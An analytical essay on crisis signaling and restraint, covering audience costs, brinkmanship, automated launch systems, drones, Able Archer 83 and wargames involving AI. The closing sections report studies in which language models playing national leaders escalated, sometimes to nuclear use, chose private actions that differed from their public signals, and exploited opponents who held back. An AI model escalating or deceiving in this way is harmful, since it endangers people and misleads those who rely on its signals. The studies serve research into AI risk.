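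President Barack Obama's experience with Syria fits this argument. In 2012 he called the use of chemical weapons a red line. After a large chemical attack in August 2013, he prepared to strike but held off. Polls at the time showed that most Americans opposed a strike. Critics attacked him for years for breaking his word, but voters would probably not have approved if he had carried out the strike.

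Survey experiments support the theory more strongly. Michael Tomz found in 2007 that Americans disapproved more of a president who made a threat and backed down than of one who stayed out from the start. But respondents learned only that the president had backed down, whereas a real president can explain why. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz later found that people are more forgiving if the president cites new information.

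Slantchev adds that the rival has to understand the penalty. An autocrat may not believe that voters can constrain a president, and could start a war by ignoring a sincere promise. A public threat can also put the rival's honor at stake, which makes it harder to give in.

Reiter (2025), in the introduction to his book *Untied Hands*, goes further and argues that leaders rarely tie their hands at all, because they want to be able to stay out of the wrong war. They prefer to sink costs, which leaves them free to change their minds. He points out that every alliance treaty since 1945 contains flexible wording that lets members decide whether to fight. This is hard to reconcile with Fearon's finding that leaders do better by tying their hands, but the two are not strictly incompatible, because a policy that works better on average can still frighten a leader who would have to live with the worst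 outcome.

Audience costs probably exist, but they are smaller and easier to escape than in the early models. A crisis that lasts minutes weakens them further, because a penalty at the next election will not influence a rival who has ten minutes to decide and has never seen such a penalty imposed.

### Leaving something to chance

Nuclear threats are especially hard to believe because carrying one out against a nuclear rival could mean suicide. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) proposed a way to make such threats more believable. If a man in a rowing boat says "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both," his companion will not believe him. If he instead starts rocking the boat so that it might tip over, she has reason to row.

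Schelling called this *brinkmanship*, which he defined as deliberately creating a recognizable risk of war that one does not completely control. He compared the brink to a slope that gets steeper toward the bottom. Someone standing on it may slip despite his best efforts and drag down the person roped to him. Schelling thought that sending American troops to Lebanon in 1958 succeeded because it was risky.

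Schelling illustrated the idea in its purest form with an imaginary black box that contains a roulette wheel. The wheel spins once a day, and each spin has a small, known chance of starting a total war. The box runs until the rival complies, and its owner cannot stop it. Because the owner never has to choose war, the rival cannot hope that the owner will lose his nerve.

The threat makes sense only if the rival can comply before the total risk gets too high. If the chance of war is 1 percent a day and B needs three days to pull its soldiers off the island, the total risk is about 3 percent. Suppose instead that the box spins once a minute, with the same 1 percent chance each time, and B's cabinet needs four hours to agree to withdraw. The chance of war before it agrees is 1 − 0.99²⁴⁰, or about 91 percent. To bring this down to 3 percent, A would have to set the risk at roughly one in 8,000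 per minute, and nobody could calibrate a real military confrontation that finely.

This problem is worst for threats meant to make a rival do something. If a threat is meant to stop B from landing troops, B can comply by staying where it is, which doesn't require its leaders to meet. A slow government can therefore comply more easily when automatic weapons guard a boundary than when they keep attacking until it gives in.

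Reiter doubts that leaders play this game. He finds that since 1945 inadvertent escalation to war has almost never happened, and that no state has deliberately created a risk of it to gain an advantage. In his view, even the Cuban missile crisis was much less dangerous than most people believe. That is a minority position, and Soviet officers shot down a U-2 during the crisis without Moscow's permission, which is evidence against it. But if Reiter is right about their motives, leaders have not wanted a black box even when they could have built something like one.

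### Handing the threat to a machine

A machine can commit a government more firmly than a promise can. Schelling noted that the more automatic a mechanism is, the less reason a rival has to test its owner's resolve. Johnson suggests that backing down may also be less humiliating if the danger comes from a device rather than from the other leader's will.

Automating a threat can make it more credible, but it also removes the means of calling the threat off. Suppose state A announces that its shore batteries will fire at any ship within five kilometers of an island, and that nobody can stop them. Rival state B's captains will take this more seriously than a warning that depends on an officer's decision. But if one of B's ships loses engine power and drifts toward the island, A cannot spare it. If A keeps an off switch, it can spare the ship, but B may then guess that A would also use the switch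 in a real confrontation.

Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off over a three-month crisis. If officers control the batteries, there is a 10 percent chance that B tries a landing, and A fights half the time, so the risk of war is 5 percent. With automatic batteries, the chance of a landing falls to 2 percent, but any landing means war. If the batteries also have a 1 percent chance each month of starting a war by mistake, that adds about 3 percent and brings the total back to about 5 percent. In this example, automation makes A more likely to keep the island but doesn't reduce the risk of war.

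A threat also has to include a promise that the rival will be safe if it complies. If the batteries might fire anyway, B has little reason to keep its distance and some reason to destroy them first.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

Writers often cite the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, or Dead Hand, as a real doomsday machine. The Soviets deployed it within two years of Stanislav Petrov's false alarm, according to Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, an extract from a book by Ben Buchanan and Andrew Imbrie. It used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions. If it detected them and the leadership had stopped communicating, it would pass launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker.

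So a person still made the last decision. *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls* (Reiter 2025) concludes that no state, including the Soviet Union, has ever given a computer the power to go to war.

Perimeter was also a poor signal, because the Soviet Union kept it secret. A secret doomsday machine is pointless as a deterrent, as the title character of the film *Dr. Strangelove* complains. But Perimeter's builders apparently wanted it to calm their own leaders, as Depp and Scharre explain. A veteran of the program told Wired that the point was to "cool down all these hotheads", as quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. Nicholas Thompson, the journalist who wrote the Wired article, says in ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* that Perimeter was still in place in 2009 but on a lower alert.

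No government is known to have used an automated launch system to threaten a rival, so researchers who want to know whether such a threat would work have to ask people to imagine one.

### The Estonia experiments

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, ran three survey experiments in Britain. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, so they could not adjust them to fit the results. All three used the same scenario, set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. President Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces.

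In one version Putin keeps control of the weapons. In the other he announces that an AI system will launch them automatically if Russia's early-warning network detects a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order, and in the automated version they also confirm that the system is on.

The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the public. Its automated version was strongly worded, saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for the second experiment, in February 2024, because a real system might include an override. In the third, in October 2024, they surveyed 117 members of Parliament (MPs). Because the sample was small, they showed each MP both versions, in random order. The table gives the effect of automation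 in each experiment.

| Question | 800 citizens | About 1,060 citizens | 117 MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would Russia carry out the threat? | 12 points more likely | More than 13 points more likely | No significant difference |
| Should Britain back down? | More support | More support, but not significant | About 9 points more support |
| Might Russia use nuclear weapons by accident? | More than 13 points more likely | More likely | No significant difference |

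In the first experiment, 20 percent of people strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 percent when it was not. But between 42 and 47 percent supported crossing it. Britain's duty to defend Estonia and a suspicion that Putin was bluffing probably explain part of this support.

The MPs' answers are harder to explain. They put the chance that Russia would carry out its threat at about 39 percent in both versions, yet they were more willing to back down from the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when a machine was involved, and wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Alternatively, the MPs may have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. Schwartz and Horowitz describe their evidence as "somewhat inconsistent" across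 the studies. In a later essay, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), they call the effects "meaningful but modest."

They had also expected automation to make Russia seem more threatening and to raise support for military spending and for keeping British nuclear weapons. It had no significant effect on any of these, perhaps because any nuclear threat already alarmed people. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that automated threats did have these effects on the public compared with a vague threat that never mentioned nuclear weapons. A government that makes such a threat may therefore win the crisis but face a better-armed rival afterward.

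The figures for accidents suggest a further problem for the country making the threat. In the first experiment, automation raised the perceived chance of a nuclear attack by about 12 points if NATO crossed the red line and by about 13 points if it did not, so backing down reduced the perceived danger to Britain by no more than it would have under an ordinary threat. People may still have wanted to back down in the hope that Putin would then switch the system off, but they could not hope for that if nobody could switch it off.

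All three experiments also leave out the hardest step, which is convincing a rival that the system is real and running. Participants were simply told that it was, and no government could count on its rival being so well informed. The MPs were also only answering a questionnaire, and seeing both versions may have led some to guess what the researchers were looking for. The results are good evidence that automation can make some people more cautious about resisting a threat, but weak evidence that a real cabinet would give in.

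### Losing a drone

Automating a launch decision makes a threat more dangerous to everyone. Replacing soldiers with uncrewed vehicles reduces the danger to the side that sends them, which can make a threat less convincing. A government that sends a patrol ship with 200 sailors on board shows that it will risk their lives, while sending a drone boat on the same route shows only that it will risk losing the boat.

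On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone worth more than $100 million. President Trump approved a strike but called it off minutes beforehand, saying that the expected 150 deaths were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He also said it would have made a big difference if someone had been on board. After a Russian fighter collided with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea in March 2023, the United States protested and continued its flights, but did not retaliate.

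Both incidents ended without a war, which is a benefit of putting fewer people at risk. The drawback is that a rival may learn it can shoot down drones with little consequence. Under the separating condition, a rival learns very little from a signal that costs every sender very little. Players in a RAND wargame likewise suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones.

Research on crewed forces supports the same conclusion. In *Strength in Signals*, Post compiled data on land, naval and air shows of force to compare how well each demonstrates resolve. In a later article, *Flying to Fail*, she concluded that air power sends a weaker signal than forces that are more costly to deploy. Drones should send a still weaker signal because they do not risk a pilot.

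Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, has argued the reverse. A government that loses no soldiers can keep fighting for years without losing public support, so its threat to continue is easier to believe. Her argument works best for long campaigns against opponents who cannot hit back. In a short crisis between two well-armed states, B wants to know whether A would accept serious losses, and a fleet of cheap drones does not show that it would.

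A can still make an uncrewed deployment a costly signal by sending equipment that it badly needs elsewhere. Suppose winning is worth 10 to a resolved A but only 4 to a bluffing A, and either would lose 6 by moving the drones. Only a resolved A would send them. A could also put a few sailors among the drones, so that an attack would kill someone. Reiter is skeptical of such *tripwires* because rivals often doubt that a few deaths would drag a country into war. The advantage of crewed forces may therefore come less from the lives at risk than from the trouble and expense of sending them.

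### Signals about AI itself

Governments may also want to show that they are handling military AI carefully. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023) applies the four types of cost to this problem. A government could tie its hands by publishing a policy on military AI or publicly promising to test its systems. It could sink costs by building expensive testing facilities, or accept installment costs by agreeing to lasting verification and to accounting for the chips in its data centers. Investing in models that people can interpret would be a reducible cost, because it is expensive at first but later benefits may offset the expense.

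These are sensible policies, but several would be weak signals under the separating condition. A careless government also wants weapons that work, so it might build the same testing facility as a careful one. Verification and chip accounting are more promising because they would burden a government with something to hide much more than an honest one. CSET acknowledges that openness conflicts with security. It also warns that officials may misread signals about technology they do not understand, and that AI companies may send messages that contradict their own government's.

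It is difficult to verify whether a weapon is automated because the difference is in the software. A drone that needs a person's permission to fire can look exactly like one that does not. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that states are very unlikely to share the source code of an automated launch system, since an enemy might find a weakness in it. They add that if automated threats work, governments have a reason to falsely claim they have such a system. A government that has secretly automated its weapons may also claim that people are in control.

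Even if A let B's experts read the code for its shore batteries, they would still have to confirm that the batteries run that code. A could publish a cryptographic fingerprint, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the program, but B would need access to the hardware to check that the installed program matches it. A could also install an update an hour after the inspectors left. And if the program were a neural network, the experts might not be able to predict how it would respond to an unfamiliar situation, even with a perfect copy.

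Schwartz and Horowitz think that a claim of automation may have some effect without proof, because a rival may not want to risk even a small chance that it is true. Doubt does not help a claim of human control in this way. If B thinks there is a 10 percent chance that A's batteries fire by themselves, it may keep its ships away, but it will hardly be reassured by A's claim that humans control them.

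Hardware is easier to check. A could build its batteries so that they cannot fire until a person inserts a physical key, and let B's inspectors examine the mechanism. Replacing the mechanism on dozens of launchers would take time and work that B might notice. The key would slow A's defenses, and a government that planned to let its batteries fire on their own would find that delay much harder to accept.

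## Visible restraint: whether holding back can still be seen and believed

Governments often reassure a rival by holding back. They leave bombers on the ground, keep ships on their own side of a strait or let an attack go unanswered. The rival then has to notice the restraint and work out the reason for it.

Restraint is harder to interpret than a threat, because an aggressor that isn't ready yet behaves much like a state that never means to attack. If A mobilizes its army, B can see the mobilization, and it usually means that A is at least considering a fight. If A's bombers stay parked, A may be peaceful, but it may also be short of fuel or planning to attack next week.

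Suppose B thinks there is a 50 percent chance that A is an aggressor, and that an aggressor has a 10 percent chance of attacking on any given day. A quiet day lowers B's estimate only to 47 percent. If A instead passes up an opening that an aggressor would have taken 80 percent of the time, the estimate falls to 17 percent.

### A step an aggressor would not risk

The political scientist Andrew Kydd built a theory of reassurance on this difference. In his account, a concession reassures a rival if an aggressor would not risk making it. Peaceful states and aggressors lose equally if the rival takes advantage of their concession. But the aggressor also gives up a chance to exploit the rival, so a peaceful state is always more willing to make the concession.

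Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe Kydd's model as a two-round game in which two states simultaneously choose whether to cooperate in each round. In the second round, a state gets 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if it alone cooperates. A peaceful state gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it exploits a cooperative rival. For an aggressor, these last two payoffs are reversed. The first round has the same payoffs multiplied by a weighting factor, which sets how much is at stake in that round.

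Suppose each state thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the other is peaceful. The table shows A's expected total over both rounds. It assumes that an aggressive B never cooperates, while a peaceful B cooperates in the first round and does so again in the second only if A cooperated in the first.

| First-round stakes, as a share of the second | Peaceful A cooperates / refuses | Aggressive A cooperates / refuses | What A's cooperation tells B |
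|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.32 / 0.04 | 0.28 / 0.08 | Very little, since both types would cooperate |
| 50% | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.20 | A is peaceful |
| 100% | 0 / 0.20 | −0.20 / 0.40 | Neither type would cooperate, so B sees no signal |

With these payoffs, first-round stakes of 40 to 67 percent separate the two types. If trust falls to 10 percent, the range shrinks to between 20 and 25 percent. Kydd concluded that peaceful states can always find a step of the right size, however little they trust each other. In practice, they have to guess at the payoffs, so they can easily miss a narrow range.

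Yoder and Haynes had people play the game in a laboratory. Medium stakes worked best, as Kydd predicted, but the effect was much smaller than in his model. Even after the most credible signals, players were still quite unsure about each other, and peaceful pairs often failed to cooperate. Low initial trust also made reassurance harder, although in theory the players needed only a smaller first step.

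### Osgood's small steps

In 1962, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method for reassuring a rival. A government announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule whether or not the rival has agreed, and invites the rival to respond with a step of its own choosing. The government makes each of its steps easy to check and always keeps enough weapons to retaliate. If the rival responds with a concession, the next step can be larger.

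Announcing a concession helps the rival notice it, because the rival then knows what to look for and when. Repeating concessions helps the rival believe them, because an aggressor loses little by making one small concession but loses more with each further one. However, the method is slow.

Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions, to which Kydd applied his theory, show how slow reassurance can be. Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985. That August he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, pointing out that the Soviets had just finished a busy series of tests, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in early 1987. In December 1987 Gorbachev signed a treaty under which his country destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States and let American inspectors check. Soviet troops began leaving Afghanistan in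 May 1988. That December he announced that he would cut the armed forces by 500,000 and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe.

American opinion shifted unevenly. In May 1988 President Reagan said his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" belonged to another era. But his successor, George H. W. Bush, began 1989 with a long policy review, and Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, suspected that Gorbachev wanted to make trouble within the Western alliance. Much of this doubt lasted until the autumn of 1989, when communist governments fell across Eastern Europe and Soviet troops there stayed in their barracks.

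An aggressor could have stopped testing for eighteen months without sacrificing much, but it would hardly have given up Poland and East Germany. This fits Kydd's theory, but the Soviet economy was failing, and a weak aggressor might also have had to retreat. The change in belief took more than four years, during which the two leaderships met regularly. In a crisis that lasts a few days, a government might have time for only one or two such steps.

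### Able Archer 83

Restraint can also reduce danger without convincing the rival of anything. In early November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. East-West relations were already bad. Two months earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Western Europe. The historian Simon Miles writes in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that the White House kept Reagan and other senior figures out of the exercise to signal that it was only a rehearsal.

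Leonard Perroots was then the head of intelligence for the US Air Forces in Europe. In *End of Tour Report Addendum* (Perroots, 1989), a memorandum he wrote as he was about to retire, he recalled learning on 5 November that Soviet fighter-bomber units in East Germany had been on heightened alert since the evening of 2 November. Each regiment had orders to arm one squadron and keep it at 30 minutes' readiness, which meant at least 108 aircraft if the order applied across East Germany. His commander, General Billy Minter, asked whether to raise the alert level of the real American forces. Perroots advised against it because he had too little evidence, and the alert level stayed the same.

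Perroots learned from a December report that a second Soviet air force had also gone on alert, with "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons." He wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known this at the time. A later CIA memorandum records his concern that another officer in his position might recommend a precautionary alert, which could lead to serious escalation.

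American analysts had also taken about a week to notice that Soviet air units had secretly stopped flying, which was a sign of danger. The alert began on a Wednesday night, and the two days without flights that followed ran into a weekend and then a national holiday on the Monday. "The absence of flying could always be explained," Perroots wrote. A government therefore cannot count on quiet airfields to show that it is peaceful, because they can also hide preparations for war.

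Historians disagree about how dangerous the episode was. In 1984, American intelligence agencies dismissed the Soviet expressions of fear as propaganda. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) reports that a presidential intelligence board concluded in 1990, after reading hundreds of documents and conducting more than 75 interviews, that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger." The board found that the Soviets had flown more than 36 intelligence flights and used helicopters to carry nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would fire them. It called Perroots's decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed."

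Miles uses archives from the Soviet Union's allies to dispute the near-war account. East German officers knew the exercise's script beforehand and wrote that it did not reflect how NATO saw the world. At its first meeting after the exercise, the Politburo discussed only domestic matters. The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to nuclear strikes, which is when leaders who feared a hidden attack would have been most worried. Miles also argues that much of the case for a near-war rests on the recollections of one man, the KGB officer and British spy Oleg Gordievsky.

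In February 1984, however, a Soviet military journal complained that NATO's exercises had become hard to tell from preparations for a real attack, according to the National Security Archive. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode, which the department deleted from its official history in 2025, concludes that the motive for the Soviet response "remains unclear."

Miles makes a strong case that the Politburo did not expect war, but raising the American alert could still have been dangerous. Soviet crews were standing by armed aircraft, and according to Perroots, analysts in Moscow expected a Western attack to begin from the same alert stage that NATO was simulating. It is not known whether Soviet commanders noticed that the real American forces had stayed at their normal alert level. Perroots's restraint may have helped by giving them nothing new to react to. Restraint of this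 kind still works when decisions are fast, because the rival doesn't have to notice or interpret anything. Kennedy's restraint after the loss of the U-2 in 1962 partly worked in the same way.

### How speed can spoil restraint

Restraint meant as a message has to last long enough for someone to notice it. If A bombs B once a day, a quiet week is obvious. But suppose A's drones hit a target every 90 seconds, and A stops them for ten minutes as a gesture of goodwill. B's software may detect the gap at once, since more than six expected strikes are missing. If B's ministers get a briefing every two hours, though, they will read that A carried out about 73 strikes instead of the usual 80. B's automatic batteries may also keep firing during the halt. A would do better to announce the halt by hotline and make it last at least as long as B's leaders need to meet and respond.

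Some restraint is invisible however long it lasts. Suppose A switches its shore batteries from automatic to manual fire. They look the same from outside. If they now take 40 seconds instead of two to lock onto an approaching drone, B might infer that a person is involved. But B would have to provoke a reaction to find out, and A could program an automatic system to wait 40 seconds. A would be slowing its defenses without reassuring B, so it has less reason to make the change.

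B can observe other software limits but may not trust them to last. If A programs its drones to stay 20 kilometers from B's coast, B can watch them turn back at the line. But A can lift the limit in seconds by sending the drones an update. An aggressor planning to attack on Tuesday loses almost nothing by accepting the limit until Monday night. B therefore learns little from the limit, because a peaceful state and an aggressor would both accept it, as they would the smallest step in Kydd's game. B might be worse off if it relaxed in response, and some language models in simulated crises have exploited an opponent who held back. A could make the limit more convincing by also moving the drones' launchers 300 kilometers inland. Bringing the launchers back would take most of a day, and B could see them coming.

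Faster warning may also lead B to react to a conciliatory move before understanding it. Pulling back a division puts trucks on the roads and increases radio traffic, much as an attack would, so software that looks for unusual activity may flag a withdrawal as well as an attack. The Soviet Union's RYaN project was an early attempt to use computers to detect preparations for a Western nuclear attack. Its proposed indicators included unusually full parking lots at government buildings and large blood drives. Soviet intelligence posts abroad had to report alarming information even if they doubted it. RYaN was still a research project during Able Archer, according to Miles, and its staff did not settle on a final list of 292 indicators until 1986.

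In June 2026 Dennis Phua of RSIS used the exercises China held around Taiwan in May 2024, shortly after President Lai Ching-te's inauguration, to describe how governments can receive warning of a rival's move before they understand it. He mainly argues that governments need less confidence to take a precaution than to decide what the move means. Leaders who cannot yet tell whether they are watching an exercise or an invasion may still raise readiness, because doing nothing seems riskier. The rival sees this and takes precautions of its own, so both sides are soon interpreting reactions to their own reactions. If China had meant to end the exercises as a gesture of restraint, a neighbor's new deployment could have given it a reason to continue.

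Phua suggests asking, before acting on an AI-generated warning, whether others would see the response, whether it could be reversed, and whether it would create commitments or narrow later options. Perroots's advice in 1983 does well on these questions. He kept watching, which the Soviets were unlikely to notice and which left Minter free to raise the alert the next day. Phua says the 2024 exercises were not an AI crisis, and he gives no example of software causing this kind of spiral. His argument is plausible because people have caused such spirals without software, and faster warnings would leave them less time to stop.

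### What better surveillance can confirm

AI can also make restraint easier to verify. The Soviet flying halt went unnoticed partly because each quiet day had an ordinary explanation. Software that compared activity at every airfield with previous weekends and holidays might have flagged the halt within a day or two. It could also confirm that a rival had grounded its bombers and show for how long.

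The more likely B was to detect preparations, the more it learns from seeing none. Suppose B again thinks there is an even chance that A is preparing an attack. If B's satellites would detect preparations only 30 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers B's estimate to 41 percent. With a detection rate of 95 percent, the estimate falls to about 5 percent. These figures assume that A cannot fool the satellites, for example by leaving decoy aircraft on the runway while the real ones disperse. They apply only to preparations a satellite can see, such as fueling and loading, not to changes in software.

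Drones can also make restraint easier to see, because a government may send them to watch a border where it would not risk a pilot. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) cites a proposal by Thomas Mahnken, Travis Sharp and Grace Kim to deter aggression through constant drone surveillance, which would reveal mobilizations early. The rival may shoot some of these drones down, so it matters how governments respond when they lose one.

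### After the loss of a drone

After Iran shot down the American Global Hawk in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike. According to The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022), the incident did not start a wider war because the aircraft was a drone. Trump also had other reasons to hold back, since he objected to the deaths expected from the strike and had campaigned against new wars in the Middle East.

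Both governments made their restraint visible by describing what they could have done. Trump announced that he had stopped a strike, which Iran might not otherwise have known. An Iranian commander said his forces had chosen not to shoot down an American patrol plane carrying about 35 people near the drone. Trump called this wise and said he appreciated it. American officials could check part of the claim because they knew where their plane had been. American restraint was only partial, since the United States carried out a cyberattack on Iran instead of the strike.

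Lin-Greenberg gives a similar example from 2015. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the next month, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The two cases differ in more than the presence of a crew, so he ran wargames in which he could hold everything else constant.

Twenty-eight people with American military experience were randomly divided into seven teams. Each team acted as a planning cell at an air operations center and had 30 minutes to recommend a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighboring ally. For four teams the aircraft was a Predator drone, and for the other three it was a similar aircraft with a crew of four, all of whom died.

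All three teams that lost a crew recommended a military strike, and none of the teams that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been a one in 35 chance that the three teams recommending strikes were the three that lost a crew. The tone of the discussions also differed. A colonel whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off," while a player whose team had lost a drone joked, "Send them a bill for the MQ-1," using the Predator's designation.

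The teams that lost drones worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks, so they proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and shows of force. A rival could mistake some of these for preparations to strike.

To compensate for the small number of games, Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers about a similar incident. They chose from five responses, ranging from no action to an airstrike on the missile site. On average, they preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot was rescued unharmed.

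The results are fairly convincing evidence that American officers respond less forcefully when no one is on board, but they don't show how elected leaders or officers in other countries would respond. Each wargame also ended with the team's recommendation, so no one played Katunia's side to judge whether the American restraint was reassuring.

Kydd's theory suggests that restraint after losing a drone might not be very reassuring. If a government loses little by not retaliating, an aggressor could hold back just as easily, so the rival learns little about its intentions. Restraint still gives both sides time by avoiding an immediate exchange of strikes. But Lin-Greenberg found in another wargame that players were readier to shoot down drones, and he expects a country's patience to wear out if it keeps losing them. In a later book, quoted in MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary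 warfare*, he writes that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder." The new rungs give governments more ways to respond without killing anyone, but they also make it easier to start a confrontation.

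## What wargames and experiments show

Evidence about AI in a crisis between nuclear powers comes mostly from simulations, because no such crisis has yet depended on AI. Researchers have put security professionals into fictional standoffs, tested how future officers respond to a machine's advice, and had language models play the leaders. These studies provide a good deal of evidence about threats, trust and escalation, but less about speed, because almost none of them varied how much time the players had.

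### Games with human players

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes an early wargame on this subject. Players fought a fictional conflict with AI and autonomous systems, and the speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also tried to signal resolve by changing how much their systems could do without human approval, though a real rival might not have noticed the change. Wong and colleagues expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

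These findings come from a single wargame, and RAND calls the work exploratory. The game shows that fast systems can contribute to escalation, but not how often this would happen. It also had no slower version of the same conflict for comparison, so it can't show whether the same players would have escalated anyway.

The 2023 CSIS games had a comparison group. In two exercises, 29 people with at least ten years of national security experience advised a fictional country, Green, whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple. The organizers randomly assigned participants either to a group that received an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI capabilities or to one that knew Purple had military AI but not how Purple used it.

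In the first round, a standoff, the two groups chose about equally forceful responses on average, and more than 60 percent of the players in each group combined different kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and sanctions. But players who knew Purple's capabilities expected its AI-assisted sensors to pick up a weak signal, so they chose the mildest responses ten times, compared with four times in the other group. Players who did not know Purple's capabilities tended to choose medium-strength moves to test how Purple would react.

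Purple then attacked, first with limited strikes on Green's ally and later with strikes across the region, including on Green's early-warning radars. The better-informed players discussed disrupting the software that Purple's leaders used to make decisions, partly to slow the crisis down. Some players in the other group worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its software giving advice based on old information. In the last round, the players who did not know Purple's capabilities chose a significantly tougher conventional response, which was the clearest difference between the groups. The two groups still gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk.

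CSIS concluded that AI is as likely to stabilize a crisis as to destabilize it. That is more reassuring than RAND's result, but 29 players are too few to rule out a large effect. Even if 5 of 14 players in one group and 10 of 15 in the other had chosen a military response, a standard test would not have counted the difference as statistically significant. The organizers had also scripted Purple to escalate whatever Green did, so no attempt at reassurance could have succeeded. They varied what players knew about AI but kept the pace of the crisis the same for everyone.

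### Do officers trust the software too much?

An officer who approves whatever the software recommends cannot catch its mistakes. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested how common this might be with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. Each cadet looked at ten pictures of aircraft, for seven or ten seconds each, and decided whether they were friendly or hostile. In most trials, an AI system or a human analyst then gave an opinion, and the cadet could change the answer. The researchers made some of the advice wrong. They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries, aged 25 or younger, who had attended university and done the same task in 2022.

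Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of the easier trials, and civilians in 9.0 percent. Those percentages appear to include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the researchers estimated that cadets would follow it 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent, after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI. Cadets also switched more often when told that the adviser had been tested extensively (8.5 percent of trials) than when told that it was still in testing (4.6 percent). Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference to them.

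The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and civilians in 45.1 percent. The researchers counted a rejection when someone did not switch to the advice. Judging by the number of trials, they seem to have included people who had the right answer from the start and had no reason to switch. If so, these figures greatly overstate how much either group distrusted the software.

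The result is encouraging for military training, though it doesn't prove that training made the difference. The cadets were volunteers, knew more about AI and had done better in the practice rounds. They were classifying pictures, with nobody's life at stake. The experiment also measured only whether people followed bad advice. It didn't test whether they missed things the software failed to point out, as people did in the experiments by Skitka and her colleagues.

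### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have used language models to simulate crises since at least 2024. That year, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make military and diplomatic decisions for invented nations. All five escalated early in the games. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that most also produced rare cases of violent or nuclear escalation, and that Xu and colleagues got similar results from 12 newer models in 2025. In another 2024 study, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when details of the scenario changed.

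Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a much longer simulation for his February 2026 paper, *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then publicly signaled what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. Payne gave each of the 30 possible actions a number for scoring, but the models saw only descriptions of the actions. Surrender was −95, returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions was 0, limited use of nuclear weapons was 450, and a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and cities was 1,000. The side that chose the more forceful action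 generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

Both sides moved at the same time. According to the paper's account of a turn, neither saw the other's latest signal until both had acted, although another passage describes signals as a way to communicate within the turn. If the first account is right, a model could never use a signal to calm its rival before the rival's next move.

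### What a deadline changed

In nine of the games, the models were told only that play would stop after 40 turns. In the other 12 games, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory at the deadline won.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further under a deadline. Payne recorded the most forceful action it took in each game. Without a deadline, the median was 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward). With a deadline, it was 900, between a threat to destroy the rival's cities (850) and a final warning before doing so (950). GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. The table shows the range of its most forceful actions in each type of scenario.

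| Scenario | Deadline | GPT-5.2's highest action |
|---|---|---|
| Test of an alliance | None | 125–250 |
| Rising power against declining power | None | 175–450 |
| Race for minerals | 15 turns | 450–725 |
| Standoff over a territory | 12 turns | 850–950 |
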